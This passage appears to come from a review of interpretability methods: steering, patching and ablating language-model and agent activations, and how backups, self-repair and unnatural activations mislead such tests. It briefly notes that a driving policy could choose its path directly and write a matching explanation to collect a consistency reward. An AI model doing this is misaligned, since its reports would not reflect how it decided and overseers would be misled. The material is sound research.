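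Editing the activations worked much less well. The researchers chose the last 12 words or word fragments (tokens) of the reasoning before the forced answer. From the activations there, a probe could predict how decided the model was, measured by

decisiveness = 1 − H / log 4,

where H is the entropy of the probabilities of the four moves. The measure is 0 if all four are equally likely and 1 if one is certain. The rank correlation between predicted and actual decisiveness was 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning.

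| Edit | Model chooses the intended move |
|---|---|
| Steering along a direction associated with the move | 3.6% |
| Steering along a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Patching a few directions from another run | 0% |
| Patching all 12 tokens from another run, best layer | 20.8% |

A model can be equally decisive about going left or right, so changing a state that encodes only decisiveness would not let an experimenter control which way the model goes. The contrast between the probe's success and the failed steering is therefore less direct than if the probe had predicted the move itself.

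The patch of all 12 tokens also left much of the relevant information in place, because it replaced activations at only one layer and the model could still use the prompt and all the earlier reasoning when it answered. The 20.8% success rate shows that these activations influence the move in some cases, but it doesn't measure how much the model relies on them overall. Okcu and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the information is unused. They had no direction known to steer this model that they could test their method on, so a failed edit could mean either that the model doesn't use the information or that the method doesn't work.

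### Unused value in strategic games

Sobotka and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B in games where part of the situation is hidden. In the simplest game, the model repeatedly plays against an opponent that chooses between actions A and B with fixed probabilities. The prompt gives the payoffs and all previous moves. A linear probe on the activations at the last word of the prompt estimates the opponent's probabilities more accurately than the model does when asked directly.

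If the decoded probability that the opponent plays A is p, and u(a, A) is the payoff from playing a against A, the best response to the belief is the action with the larger

p · u(a, A) + (1 − p) · u(a, B).

Always playing the best response to the model's decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. This share exaggerates the loss, because it includes games where the model played the better action 99% of the time and earned only slightly less. But the average loss was also large. Llama's own play achieved only 34.4% of the possible gain over random play, and best-responding to its decoded belief would have achieved 96.2% of the remainder. Replacing each model's mixture of actions with its most likely action did not change the conclusion.

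Much of this loss may have little to do with beliefs. In the study's sample prompt, the model gets 9.6 for playing B if the opponent plays A and 7.9 if the opponent plays B, compared with 4.2 and 4.4 for playing A. It should therefore play B whatever it expects the opponent to do. Since Sobotka and colleagues drew the payoffs at random, one action is better against both of the opponent's moves in about half of the games. The opponent's probabilities are also easy to estimate by counting its past moves. A linear predictor trained on the information in the prompt performed nearly as well as the probe, so an outsider could probably have played about as well without looking inside the model.

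The models also favoured the letter A. When A was the best response, they often gave it a probability above 0.9, but they gave B a much lower probability when B was best. Switching the order of the two actions did not remove the preference for A. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias and strongly affected the models' play, but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the models use the decoded belief by steering along the probe's weight vector. They then compared the model's action probabilities with those in a counterfactual game where the opponent actually had the targeted strategy. Steering brought play closer to the counterfactual in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. The belief therefore has some influence, but this measure doesn't show how far play moved.

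In a poker game with three players and 20 cards, researchers steered models towards the belief that an opponent held a higher card. For gpt-oss-20B, the result was close to chance. This comparison is harder to pass because, in the counterfactual game, the opponent holds the higher card and bets accordingly. Steering changes only the decoded belief about the card, so it might not reproduce the model's response to those bets, even if the model used that belief.

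The lost payoff and the weak steering can each occur without the other, so they are not necessarily signs of the same failure. The table shows four imaginary agents, all with an accurate decodable belief, in games where the best action depends on the opponent.

| How the agent chooses | Steering the belief changes its action | It loses payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Plays the best response to the belief | Yes | No |
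| Plays the worst response to the belief | Yes | Yes |
| Works out the best action from past moves by another route | No | No |
| Always plays A | No | Yes, whenever B is better |

The payoff comparison requires no intervention and shows only that someone with the decoded information could have played better. Steering tests whether the state affects the action, whether or not the effect improves play. Sobotka and colleagues point out that their payoff result holds however the probe's direction relates to the model's internal computation. They suggest, as one possible reason for the poor play, that the model does not fully use the information.

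The gap may also be smaller in stronger models. For GPT-5.4 mini, whose activations are not public, the gap largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

### Following an edit through later turns

When agents interact, each action becomes part of what the others see. A researcher who edits one decision and then replays the rest of the recorded conversation will miss how the other agents would have responded to the edit. Suppose two agents each copy the other's previous move, and both begin by cooperating (C). An edit makes the first agent defect (D) in round 3.

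| First agent's moves | Rounds 1 to 10 | Changes of action |
|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | C C C C C C C C C C | 0 |
| Edit, with the recorded history | C C D C C C C C C C | 2 |
| Edit, with later rounds played again | C C D C D C D C D C | 8 |

In the replay, the first agent sees its partner keep cooperating, so it goes back to cooperating too. In real play, the partner copies the defection in round 4, the first agent copies it back in round 5, and the copying continues to the end. Later turns can also undo an edit, as when the Sokoban agent returned to a better route once the researchers stopped editing its plan.

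Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found a large difference of this kind. Cheap talk means messages that don't bind the players or directly affect their payoffs. Pairs of small language models played ten rounds of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, with or without exchanging one-sentence messages before each round. Messages reduced the rate at which agents switched actions between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%. For Granite 3.3 8B, the reduction was 73.5 percentage points. But when the researchers deleted only the partner's latest message and kept the recorded history, Granite's expected switching rate hardly changed. Most of the effect must have built up over the game or come from something other than the latest message.

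They therefore let the game continue when they edited activations. For Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3 7B, they defined a direction as the difference between the average activations after messages that stressed mutual benefit and those after messages that put the sender first. They removed this direction from the activations in one layer whenever an agent chose an action in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not while the agents wrote their messages. They paired each edited game with an unedited game that used the same random seed.

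Removing the direction in layer 22 raised Qwen's switching rate from 6.0% to 70.0%. In Falcon, removing the direction in layer 20 raised the rate by 58 percentage points. Qwen's choices were still confident after the edit, with an average entropy of 0.125, compared with 0.693 for an even split between the two actions. The edit therefore made Qwen alternate regularly rather than play at random. Testing a single round could have shown a confident choice and missed the instability.

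In the main experiment, Qwen had switched in 85.2% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds without messages and 13.1% with them. The edit therefore moved its behaviour most of the way back to what it had been without communication, as expected if the direction carries the influence of the messages. However, Lorè and colleagues did not repeat the removal with random directions, so removing some other direction in the same layer might have had a similar effect. Removing the corresponding directions in layers up to 18 caused no significant increase in switching, which shows that not every such edit has this effect, but late layers may be more sensitive to edits. The result establishes that behaviour over whole games depends on this component, but the component may represent the recommended action rather than the attitude behind it, because the two kinds of message also recommended different actions.

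### Robots that write out their reasoning

The driving policy that Foutter and colleagues trained writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision such as "turn right", and then produces a path for the car:

scene → description → justification → decision → path.

Mechanistic faithfulness requires the path to follow the written steps even after someone overwrites one of them. If zₖ is that step and z′ its replacement, the exact condition is

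P(path | do(zₖ = z′), scene, earlier steps) = Σ P(later steps | zₖ = z′) · P(path | last step),

where the sum runs over all possible later steps. The scene and the earlier steps do not appear on the right-hand side, which is too strict for driving if taken literally. "Turn right" does not specify the position of the kerb, so the policy still needs the camera images to steer safely. A more realistic requirement is that the images may adjust the path but may not restore the manoeuvre that the original text described.

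Training directly for this property would require interventions on the reasoning, which Foutter and colleagues consider generally impractical. They instead trained a second model, Pinocchio, to judge whether five pairs of items are consistent, for example whether the description matches the scene and whether the path carries out the decision. The driving policy's reward combines the accuracy of its path with Pinocchio's judgements,

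reward = −(path error) + Σ log P(pair is consistent),

plus a term for using the right format. They tested the policies on about 20,000 German driving scenarios, after training on American ones.

| Training | Path error | All five pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Reward for accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Reward for accuracy and consistency | 4.32 | 61.4% |

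The consistency reward made the written reasoning match the scene and the path more often, but slightly reduced accuracy. The size of the improvement depends on the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also labelled Pinocchio's training data. Four human annotators checked 100 of the examples Gemini had labelled, and its labels matched the majority's judgement on most of them.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not ensure that the reasoning produces the path. A policy could choose the path directly from the images, write a matching explanation, and receive the same reward.

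They also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images and checked whether both the reasoning and the path responded. Their policy succeeded in about five scenes (7.6%) and the best alternative in about three (4.6%). Even a much larger difference would not show whether the reasoning guides the car, because a hazard in the image can change the reasoning and the path separately. Testing this requires editing the reasoning while keeping the images the same, as Lin and colleagues did when they replaced a driving model's reasoning and its decisions got worse.

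## When an intervention gives the wrong answer

An intervention shows how an altered network behaves. This tells us about the unaltered network only if everything outside the edit keeps working as usual. Otherwise, the test can give a false negative, where the edit does not change the action even though the network uses the state, or a false positive, where the edit changes the action even though the network ordinarily acts without using the state.

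### States that cover for each other

Take the two-unit policy again, in which u and v both copy the observation, but let both units drive the action:

a = sign(u + v).

The table shows what happens when the observation is +1.

| Edit | u + v | Action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | +1 |
| Delete v | 1 | +1 |
| Give v the opposite value, −1 | 0 | Undecided |
| Delete both | 0 | Undecided |
| Give both the opposite value | −2 | −1 |

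If a policy adds two units that each copy an observation of 1 or −1, a researcher who deletes one unit at a time may see no change in the action and wrongly conclude that neither unit matters. Recording the sum as well as the action would reveal the effect, since deleting either unit halves the sum. Swapping in the opposite value is a stronger test than deletion, and swapping both values reverses the action. If the sum included a third copy of the observation, swapping one unit when the observation is 1 would lower the sum from 3 to 1 and leave the action unchanged, so the researcher would have to swap at least two units to change it.

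Deletion correctly shows that the policy would have acted the same way without v, but it is a mistake to conclude from this that v contributes nothing.

### Backup heads in language models

Language models also contain backup components. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The researchers found three attention heads that copy the right name, "Mary", into the answer. When they replaced the outputs of all three with averages, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the researchers named the eight most influential ones backup heads.

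They suspected the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, which encourages it to develop backups. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a DeepMind language model trained without dropout. When they removed the output of an attention layer in the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of the loss on average. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before, and the rest from layers of neurons that normally suppress the leading answer and now suppressed it less.

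To find backups, a researcher has to remove several parts at once. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore 10,296 pairs, and a backup may appear only after three heads have gone. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, avoid the search by starting from a known set of important heads. They remove each remaining head twice, once with the known set in place and once without it, and calculate

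growth = (size of the effect without the set) − (size of the effect with the set).

A backup should have a high growth score. In GPT-2 small, this score ranked a documented backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best conventional score, which used only the intact network. Removing the three copying heads together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

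Gong and colleagues also checked that the backup heads compensate for the removed ones. Removing the three copying heads reduced the model's margin in favour of the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29. When they also froze the backup heads at their ordinary outputs, so that they could not respond to the removal, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

### Repair, counterweight or side effect

Deleting a component can have little effect even when there is no backup that stays idle until another part fails. Suppose an early component adds 1 to the score of an answer, and a later one reads that contribution and subtracts 0.7. Deleting the early component removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3. That is the correct total effect of the early component, but it understates the 1 that the component adds directly.

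Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent self-repair is of this kind. They studied four language models that judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers paired each statement with one of the opposite truth value and set the neuron to a range of values v. If its activation is a on the original statement and a′ on the partner, the dose is

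λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′).

The dose is 1 when the neuron is undisturbed, −1 when it has the partner's value, and 0 halfway between. Ordinary ablation can produce a dose far outside this range. If a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, setting it to zero gives a dose of −4. The researcher meant to remove the signal, but has pushed the activation four times as far past the midpoint as the false statement would.

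A part that switches on only when the signal is lost should contribute the same amount until some threshold and then more. Ahmad and colleagues instead found contributions that changed roughly in a straight line with the dose,

contribution = constant + γλ,

where a negative γ means that the part opposes the neuron. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the doses in between with a median error of 9% of the part's range. In GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

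These results weaken the idea that the parts lie dormant, but do not rule it out. Other smooth curves could have passed the same test, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, and three of the ten heads did not fit. On either account, a small effect from deleting a part is not a reliable sign that the part does little.

Some compensation is a by-product of arithmetic. Before a language model scores the possible next words, it divides its final activations by a measure of their size. Removing a head often makes the activations smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write the change in the correct word's score, when the replacement contributes nothing, as

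change = (k − 1) · score − k · d,

where d is the head's own contribution and k is the old size divided by the new. With a score of 15, a contribution of 0.5 and a k of 1.02, the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. In their experiments, this effect offset roughly 30% of a head's contribution on average, though they warn that the figure is imprecise. Compensation also varied greatly between prompts, and removing a helpful head sometimes improved the prediction.

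They recommend either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding ablation to zero, which changes the size most. Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed in the name-copying circuit. Their ranking of the backups improved from 94.1% to 98.3%, so those backups are not a side effect of normalisation.

### When the network reacts to the edit

An edit can also make the network take its information from elsewhere. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b add three-digit numbers in written steps. In a step such as "511 + 30 = 541", they changed 511 to 611 and checked whether the model then wrote 641. At this step it did so in 21.1% of cases, which suggests that the written number usually has little influence.

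The researchers then repeated the test with the model's attention fixed to patterns from other, unaltered sums. Attention determines which earlier words the model draws on. The model wrote the altered sum 73.3% of the time with these patterns, and 14.7% of the time with patterns from other altered sums. It therefore seems to rely on the written number normally, but not when the number contains an error. Changing the activations worked better in the middle layers than in early ones, perhaps because the attention can still shift after an early edit.

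Failed edits need rechecking because an edit can miss some of the pathways through which a state affects behaviour. Steering redirected gpt-oss-20b in only 3.6% of cases, but it may have left other pathways intact. In Sokoban, researchers found that the agent's planned route had a much larger effect on its behaviour when they edited the channels that carry it.

### The dispute over the parietal cortex

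Neuroscientists have met the same problem in monkeys. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex, neurons' firing follows the evidence as a monkey decides, for example, which way a cloud of dots is moving. It also reflects where the monkey will look to report its decision. Yet when Katz and colleagues silenced LIP with a drug in 2016, the monkeys' choices did not change. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* (2018) contrasts this result with experiments in which silencing LIP did affect free choices between targets, and notes that the 2016 result casts doubt on LIP's role in perceptual decisions.

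In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced about one and a half times as much tissue, in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys, and followed the choices trial by trial. At first, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere less often. In the sessions with a clear bias, they were right about 60% of the time when the correct target was on that side and 80–100% when it was on the other. The bias shrank over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone after 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received the drug, the bias also weakened from session to session.

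An average over many trials or sessions could therefore have hidden a real effect. Compensation may not be the only reason for the earlier result. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections missed many of the relevant neurons, and that the earlier task gave the monkeys less reason to accumulate evidence over time. They did not establish which tissue compensates. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* (2025) cites further inactivation experiments that support a causal role for LIP in evaluating what the monkey sees.

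An agent with a memory can recover from an edit over several steps, as the Sokoban agent did when it found a better route, even if its weights are fixed and it cannot relearn between sessions as a monkey can. It therefore helps to report how an edit's effect changes over time.

Jeurissen and colleagues also mention the opposite error. A monkey may lose an ability after an injection even though the silenced tissue does not provide it, because the injection can disturb other areas connected to that tissue.

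### Activations that never occur naturally

Edits to a network can cause similar disturbances by producing activations that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (ICLR 2026). Suppose a pair of activations always lies within a circle of radius 1 around zero, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They prove that exhaustively patching single coordinates must take activations outside their natural region unless that region is a box with its sides along the axes. They also found that three common intervention methods took the activations of real networks outside their usual distribution.

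This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. When the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, an unnatural addition d has no effect on the result if Wd = 0, since

W(h + d) = Wh + Wd = Wh.

It is also harmless if later layers read only the sign of a quantity and the edit leaves the sign alone.

Grant and colleagues give an example of a harmful case in a small network with three hidden units that output zero unless their input is positive. The network assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs sum to more than zero and to class B otherwise. A researcher calculates the difference between the average activations of the two classes and adds it to each class-B activation.

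| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed, but the first works through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. That edit's success is therefore not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

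One safeguard they propose is moving the edited activations to the nearest point among the mixtures of natural class-A activations. In this example, that cancels both edits, including the one that worked through an ordinary unit, because the nearest point is the average of the two class-A activations, which the network does not assign to class A. They also suggest checking which units become active, which is more informative here because it distinguishes the two edits.

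An edit may also disrupt the network only in certain contexts, so a test in a single context can miss the problem. In an extended version of the example, the network has a third class, C, and receives an extra number as context. The first edit produces class A, as intended, when that number is below 0.75, but above 0.75 it produces class C, which the unedited network never chooses for numbers below 1.

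Distributed Alignment Search looks for a rotation in which patching has the predicted effect. Grant and colleagues added a penalty that pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended meaning. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the edits' divergence from natural activations without making them less successful. In small artificial networks, training with a version of the penalty alone found directions that worked better on new classes. But even a small divergence can activate a hidden pathway, so the penalty only lowers the risk.

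### Waking a dormant pathway

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described a case that is harder to detect, in which a direction controls the output by combining two parts that have no effect separately. A network with three units shows the arithmetic:

p = x, q = 0, r = x, score = r + 2q.

Only unit r carries the observation x to the score. Unit p varies with x, but nothing takes it as input, and unit q could affect the score but never varies.

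Let x be −1, so that the units are (−1, 0, −1) and the score is −1. The researcher patches from a run in which x is +1 and the units are (1, 0, 1). Copying p changes nothing, and neither does copying q, which is 0 in both runs. But copying the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) raises both p and q by 1. The units become (0, 1, −1), and the score is

−1 + 2 · 1 = 1,

exactly as if x had been +1. Patching from −1 into +1 reverses the score just as neatly, so running both noising and denoising would not expose the problem. Meanwhile r, the unit that normally carries the information, has not changed.

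Grant and colleagues classify this as another divergence, because q takes a value it never has naturally. Repeating the patch while holding q at 0 fixes the problem. The misleading direction then has no effect, while patching r still works.

Researchers disagree about how much such cases matter. Ahmad and colleagues cite a published reply that contests the claim about dormant pathways. The example proves only that a successful patch can work in this way. To find out whether a particular patch does, a researcher has to check what it activates in that network.

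### Mappings that do the work themselves

A flexible mapping can mislead even if every edited activation is natural. Researchers can replace the rotation in Distributed Alignment Search with a more powerful mapping. However, Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful mapping can align a network with any algorithm.

Suppose a network stores two bits, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₁. Someone claims that it uses a more roundabout method:

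V = 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0;

output = 1 if V and x₂ differ, otherwise 0.

The claimed method gives the right output for every input, but the network never compares its bits. A nonlinear mapping can make the comparison instead. It calculates V from the stored bits, and when the researcher sets V to a new value, it keeps x₂ and changes x₁ to match. For example, starting from (0, 0), setting V to 1 writes (1, 0), and the network outputs 1, as the claimed method predicts. The method's predictions are correct for all such interventions, and every resulting pair of bits is one the network also stores without intervention.

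No linear mapping can do this. Copying V from (0, 1) into (0, 0) must raise the first bit, while copying V from (1, 1) into (1, 0) must lower it. The difference between source and target is the same in both cases, so a linear patch would make the same change. Testing on new inputs would not expose the nonlinear mapping, because it gives the right result for all of them. It is better to keep the mapping simple and to fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained network, much as control tasks test whether a probe can learn arbitrary labels. If the algorithm fits the untrained network just as well, the fit probably comes from the mapping rather than from anything the trained network learned.

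### Which control meets which fault

Each of the usual controls addresses a particular fault and can miss others.

| Control | Fault it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of the same length | Any push of this size has the effect | A dormant pathway that only certain directions reach |
| Swapping in values from another input, at their natural size | The edit pushes a state beyond its usual range | Natural values in unnatural combinations |
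| Editing several sites at once | Other parts cover for the edited one | General damage, which may grow with the number of sites |
| Measuring effects on unrelated behaviour (selectivity) | The edit damages the network generally | A dormant pathway that affects only the behaviour in question |
| Predicting in advance which action should follow | A malfunction passes for success | A mapping fitted to make the prediction come true |

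Matching random edits by length may not be strict enough, because two edits of equal length can disturb the output very differently. For a stricter comparison, Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the copying heads in the damage they caused, the size of the change in the output, and their depth in the network. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups. The ranking was right 40% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

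The paper also measured selectivity by how much each removal changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. Removing the heads chosen by the paper's method, along with the copying heads, changed these predictions by 0.14 on a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. The change was 0.24 for a random selection and 0.47 for heads chosen by a conventional gradient-based score. The damage to name-copying was therefore unlikely to result from a general breakdown of the model.

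In the arithmetic experiment, Kang and colleagues counted separately how often the model wrote the sum implied by the altered number, the original sum, or something else. Predicting a specific sum let them distinguish reliance on the altered number from confusion, which they could not have done if they had counted every change as a success. The experiment shows the limits of natural values, since 611 is an ordinary number but does not belong in that sum.

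### From "can control" to "ordinarily controls"

A successful edit shows that setting the state can change the action. That may be enough for someone who only wants to steer the agent. Editing the state along the direction (1, 1, 0) in the three-unit network does control the score, but in ordinary operation r controls it.

To show that a state ordinarily drives the action, a researcher needs evidence that the state varies in ordinary runs and that swapping its values produces the predicted actions. The effect should also pass through units that are operating as they do in ordinary runs. The researcher can also change the observation while holding the state at its old value. If the observation acts through the state, the action should stay the same, or at least change less than it would if the state were free to change.

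In the three-unit network, changing x from −1 to +1 while holding r at −1 keeps the score at −1. Holding the component along (1, 1, 0) instead also keeps the score at −1, because it pushes q to −1. If q stays at its usual value of 0, however, the score rises to +1, which shows that the observation does not normally act through that direction.

The test can also show that two units share control of an action. In the policy a = sign(u + v), if we change the observation but hold only v at its old value, the action is undecided. If we hold both units at their old values, the action stays the same. Each unit therefore transmits part of the observation's effect on the action, even though deleting either one alone changes nothing.
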